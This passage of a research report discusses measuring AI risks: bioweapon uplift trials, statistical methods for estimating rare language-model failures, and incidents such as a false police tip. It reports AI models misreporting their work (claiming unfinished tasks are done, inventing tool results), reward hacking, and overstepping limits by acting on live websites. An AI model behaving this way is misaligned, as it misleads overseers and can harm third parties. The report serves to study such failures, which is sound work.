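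"About as safe as the average human" therefore describes the risk of disclosure poorly, in any of its meanings. An average person can't disclose virology they have never learned, and a virologist can usually tell a colleague from a stranger with no reason to ask. Developers have to add that restraint to a model separately, through assistant training, filters on requests or limits on who gets access. Removing hazardous text before training would instead make the model more like the average person, at least in that subject.

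### What developers conclude

Developers began to add strong protections before they had proof that their models were dangerous. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, as having high capability in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging that it lacked definitive evidence. These decisions are better evidence of the risks the companies couldn't rule out than of what their models could do.

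Some of the early tests were very small. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. In groups of that size, one unusually capable participant can noticeably change the average. The institute listed no comparable trial for the six other developers it examined. Anthropic ran further uplift trials in biology for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

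Anthropic distinguished two levels of danger in its assessment of Mythos 5.1. The first is significant help for people with basic technical training who want to produce known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic found it hard to say whether the model had reached this level, so it assumed the model had and applied protections to match. With these in place, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk to be low but not negligible.

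A model would reach the higher level if it could replace one of the world's few leading specialists in developing a new kind of weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not, partly because the model lacked new ideas, had poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch.

Much of the evidence comes from human reviewers, who scored the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, the score for specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No reviewer has yet given any model a 4. The chemistry ratings are hard to interpret because there were so few reviewers and their scores differed so much.

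Anthropic also reports an exercise with a beneficial purpose, protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with someone skilled at using language models. Two of the five teams included a specialist in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model. No group attempted the task without a model to confirm this, and the teams only wrote plans. Still, the exercise suggests that a model can supply much of the expertise that trained scientists lack in a neighbouring field.

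MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed Anthropic's decision, urged the company to run more tests with people, work with third parties to develop new tests of the higher danger level, and commission independent risk assessments. These requests seem reasonable because so much depends on a handful of reviewers.

Nuclear weapons receive less attention in these assessments. Anthropic concentrated its early evaluations on biological weapons because of their potential consequences, and its definitions of dangerous capabilities for Mythos 5.1 include chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones. There is much more evidence on human error in nuclear work than on what models add.

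### Accidents and deliberate misuse

The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 also found a weakness relevant to accidents. The model tended to produce optimistic plans that dismissed practical obstacles, though it readily revised them when challenged. Some of its figures were guesses, and others were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to question the model caught more of these errors, while others kept using them. Anthropic says the problem may be worse in the version most reviewers used, which lacked the usual training to decline harmful requests.

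Under HEART, an unfamiliar task is up to 17 times as error-prone as a familiar one, and novices are also the least able to notice bad advice. A model that gives good instructions could reduce the errors that come from unfamiliarity. One that reassures people when it should warn them could make a trainee feel familiar with a task without being any better at it. A careful human supervisor would more often ask what the trainee had done before. Such misplaced reassurance is hard to attribute to imitation, since reinforcement learning can also reward answers that sound confident.

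The same unreliable advice also hinders a novice who intends harm. This offers some protection, but any improvement that makes models safer for students will weaken it. It also does little to stop people who can check the advice themselves. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with university-level training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues could test this in only one task, growing cells, and found no sign of it, but nearly all their participants had little experience, so the comparison covered a narrow range.

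A case from September 2026 fits the suggestion better. CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) that Anthropic had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. One case can't show who is most likely to misuse a model, and the phrase "could support" doesn't establish what the scientists intended. But trials with novices would be a poor measure of the danger from users like these, who already know which answers to doubt.

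## Failures measured and reported in systems in public use

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people query language models billions of times a day. In a system that answers a billion queries a day, a failure with a probability of one in a hundred million per query happens about ten times a day. If the failures are independent, a day without one comes about once in 60 years.

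Ordinary testing will almost certainly miss such a failure. A tester would need about 300 million random queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If a million queries produce no failure, the rate is probably below three in a million, which still allows up to 3,000 failures a day.

As with the plant's logs, the failure rate can be low overall but high in particular contexts. If one query in ten million puts the model in a context where it fails 10% of the time, and every other query is safe, the overall failure rate is one in a hundred million, but the hundred people a day who send those queries each have a one in ten chance of getting a failure.

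People would also fail often at this scale. A technician who misses one check in a thousand would miss a million in a billion, so ten failures a day don't make a model worse than people. But a billion queries to one model are less varied than a billion queries to different people, because a prompt that makes the model fail for one user will probably make it fail for anyone else who tries it.

### Failures common enough to count

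OpenAI has published failure rates from real ChatGPT conversations. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write a replacement. Another model then checked the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same checks on its real replies. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, from about 700,000 conversations in March 2026.

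| Failure | Forecast per 100,000 replies | Observed per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claims to have finished work that it hasn't | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Misstates or invents the results of a tool | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claims first-hand experience of the physical world | 15.4 | 34.5 |
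| Helps with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts for several models were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. The forecast for the browser trick was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulation didn't match the real product closely enough. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, though they were better for most of the failures whose rates changed substantially. The sample leaves out business customers and conversations with attached files, and the model that did the checking can make mistakes.

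The table gives some clues about where failures come from. One would expect a model that imitates human writing to claim it has visited a place, since people write about their travels. The browser trick is harder to trace to human writing. OpenAI classifies it as reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the intended task, and it first appeared with GPT-5.1. Invented tool results rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which came out about three months apart. Human writing can't have changed that much in that time, so later training or a change to the product is a more likely cause.

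This method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A one-in-a-hundred-million failure is 500 times rarer than that.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate rarer failures in two steps. They measure the probability of a harmful answer to each test query, even if the model never gives one during the test. This probability is the rate in context for a single prompt. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases.

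Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Their rule is

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k),

where C and k are positive numbers fitted to the ten most dangerous test queries. The rule comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar extremes. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel.

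Suppose a developer tests a thousand queries and measures the first two rows of this table. The rule then gives the other three.

| Queries | Probability of a harmful answer to the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

Sampling one answer to each of the thousand queries would almost certainly produce nothing harmful. But a million similar queries would probably include one for which about one in fifteen sampled answers is harmful.

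Jones and colleagues tested the rule on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A Claude model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the most dangerous among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), though 72% were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones, was off by a factor of about 250. Underestimates, the more dangerous kind of error, made up 72% of its forecasts, compared with 34% for the new rule.

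Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is often tiny, so a factor of 50 is less serious than it sounds. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing the key information, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the most dangerous query would succeed more than half the time.

They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each query gets a single reply, for up to 500,000 queries. With pᵢ as the probability for query i, this is

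1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

It can be high even if no single query is likely to succeed. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 when they started from 1,000 queries.

Jones and colleagues tested no forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation, but going from a thousand queries to a billion is a jump of six. They also drew the evaluation queries and the later ones from the same source, whereas real users find new purposes for a model, and malicious ones change their wording until something works. The plant's log could easily be missing from the evaluation queries, and a curve fitted to the others would then not account for it.

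### Words too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a model's top choice for what comes next. Their three models, with one, two and four layers, were small enough that they could measure the true rates by running about 4.3 billion prompts for each model and format. The prompts were strings of randomly chosen tokens in eight formats, such as computer code or Spanish words. They then chose tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method only about 65,000 runs, too few to expect even one example by chance.

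Two of the methods used importance sampling. They draw prompts from an altered distribution, q, in which the rare token appears more often, and then correct for the alteration:

estimated rate = average of [p(x) / q(x)] × (1 if the token appears, 0 if not),

where p(x) is the prompt's original probability. If the altered distribution makes a prompt 10,000 times as common, each success with that prompt counts for only one 10,000th. One version adjusted each position in the prompt separately, and the other took a random walk through whole prompts.

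The other two methods recorded numbers inside the model on ordinary prompts, fitted a distribution to them and extended it to the rare event, without looking for examples of it. Importance sampling did better than this extrapolation. The version that adjusted positions separately was better on the smaller models, and the random walk on the larger ones. The simplest extrapolation was barely better than guessing the same rate for every token.

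Importance sampling still has to find an example of the failure. It would probably give an estimate of zero for a behaviour planted behind an unguessable trigger phrase, like those in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Wu and Hilton therefore remain interested in methods that use a model's internal state, even though theirs performed worse than importance sampling. Their test also used single tokens and random prompts, which are very different from a dangerous conversation.

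### Asking the same question thousands of times

Later work applied these ideas to full answers. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five open models, without trying to get around their safety training. They first took one answer per request at temperature zero, then sampled 10,000 at temperature one.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on the single try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
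|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Safety training had made harmful answers rare without eliminating them. That matters most for disclosures, since a persistent user needs only one.

They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples when they altered each model's internal state to make it less safe, sampled from the altered version and corrected the result as above. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a figure measured for one wording may be far off for another.

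Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, estimate rare failure rates by extrapolating from a less safe model. They blend the predictions of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy that no longer refuses requests. As the original model's share of the blend rises, the logarithm of the failure rate falls in roughly a straight line. For example, if the blend fails 10% of the time when the original's share is 50%, and 1% of the time when it is 60%, extending the line gives a failure rate of one in a million for the original alone.

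They tested the method on requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row. Some of these succeeded within 100,000 tries and others did not. The method distinguished the two groups as well as plain sampling did, using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it outperformed importance sampling. But this tests whether the method can rank requests by risk, which is easier than estimating the rates accurately. The straight line is also not guaranteed to hold in other models.

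Some methods produce many failures on purpose, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe. An agent that deletes files will also delete them during a test. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, at least avoid building a less safe model by sampling only from the original one. They focus more of the sampling on the unfinished answers that look most likely to go wrong.

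A precise estimate also needs realistic prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long answers, using as few as 200 evaluations. But their prompts were artificial strings of tokens, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

### Making rare failures rarer

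Ordinary reinforcement learning works less well against rarer failures, because it directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model happens to produce that answer in training. To address this, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) train a second model to find the bad answers the first is most likely to give, then train the first to make those answers less probable (*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*).

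They began with a small model that completed one sentence with at most two tokens, so they could calculate the total probability of offensive words exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first, then barely reduced it further. The new method kept reducing it without lowering the average score. On two larger models, with 135 million and about a billion parameters, the new method struck a better balance between raising the average score and avoiding bad answers.

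Both models are still far smaller than those in public use. Zhao and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to a model that already behaves well, since the second model would have few bad answers to learn from. They also warn that the second model is, in a sense, trained to be harmful, so a capable one could do serious damage if someone stole it.

### Four incidents

Published incidents supply details that the statistics lack. Like medical case reports, they can establish that something happened and sometimes suggest why. In each of the following cases, the model might have copied a rare human text or made a mistake that people also make, but later training or the design of the product might also be the cause.

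In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, advised people to put glue in pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. Someone had made the same suggestion as a joke on Reddit about eleven years earlier, and Google acknowledged afterwards that some summaries had drawn on sarcastic forum posts. This is the clearest case of copying, but the model didn't need to have memorised the joke, because the product searches the web and gives the model the pages it finds. The prompt didn't lead the model to imitate a joker either, since the model presented the suggestion as serious advice. If it had recognised that the post's author was joking, it would have carried on joking or ignored the post. It failed to infer what kind of author had written the post that Google's system gave it.

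In 2023, the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave offered a recipe bot that suggested meals from whatever ingredients a customer typed in. One user entered household chemicals, and the bot proposed a drink that would have given off toxic gas. The model probably wasn't copying a recipe, since people who write about mixing these chemicals are nearly always warning against it. A human cook would have noticed that the ingredients weren't food. The bot seems to have treated everything on the list as an ingredient, as recipes normally do, and the product accepted things no one should eat. The company complained that a small minority of people had used the bot inappropriately. That describes this user fairly, but a check on the ingredients would have stopped the recipe whatever the user's motive.

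The third case, which doctors described in 2025, involved injury to a 60-year-old man who had replaced the salt in his diet with a bromide compound for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He arrived at hospital with paranoia and hallucinations, and recovered after treatment for bromide poisoning. The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked it a similar question, the answer included bromide as a substitute and a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning.

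Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the model may have repeated an accurate statement from a context that had nothing to do with food. It may also have misunderstood the question, or the man may have misunderstood the answer. Nobody can tell which of these happened without seeing his conversation. Even if the model did recommend bromide as food, nobody could tell from the record whether the recommendation came from its original training or from what its developers did afterwards.

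### A false tip to the police

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including one belonging to the Philadelphia police, during tests and internal use. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026). It came to a site about unsolved murders and filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them, according to WPXI's *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026). A spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026).

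Imitation could explain part of this. On a page for submitting tips, a tip is the natural thing to write next, like another entry in a half-finished log. But people who visit such a page rarely invent evidence, and a person testing web forms would probably realise that this one was real. The design of the test looks like a more direct cause, since Anthropic had told the model to make up tasks and perform them on live pages. The published accounts don't show how much each influence contributed.

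In September 2026, Anthropic identified two recurring problems in cases where its models had acted on the real internet during cybersecurity exercises. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it would do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. People have both failings, but reward training can also produce them if it favours finishing the task over stopping to check. The resemblance to people therefore doesn't prove that the models learned these failings from human writing.

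### What incident reports leave out

Like the laboratory accident counts, incident reports usually omit the number of uses that went well. Ten reported failures could come from ten thousand uses or ten billion, and the failure rate would be a million times higher in the first case. Some failures are also never reported. A ridiculous answer spreads quickly on social media, while someone who follows slightly bad advice may never find out that it was bad. Even the company running the model can be slow to notice. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it.

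Companies occasionally publish the missing totals. After the pizza incident, Google said it had found content policy violations in fewer than one in seven million of the queries that produced a summary. But bad advice that looks harmless may not violate a content policy, so this figure could leave out failures like the pizza advice. For the cybersecurity incidents, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Anthropic had searched that many transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet. If each model did so once, the rate would be about one transcript in 120 million. But in most of those transcripts the model presumably had no opportunity to do anything similar, so the rate among the rest could be far higher.

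The reports also don't compare the systems with people. The bromide case can't show whether ChatGPT is more dangerous than a person unless we know how often people get equally bad dietary advice from friends, books and websites, and how often they follow it. A friend might know no chemistry and suggest nothing, while a pharmacist would probably ask what the substitute was for. Researchers could put the same questions to pharmacists, ordinary people and several models, and have doctors grade the answers without knowing where they came from. They could then repeat the test with the kind of misleading context that real users supply, for example by wording a question about food so that it reads like one about cleaning.
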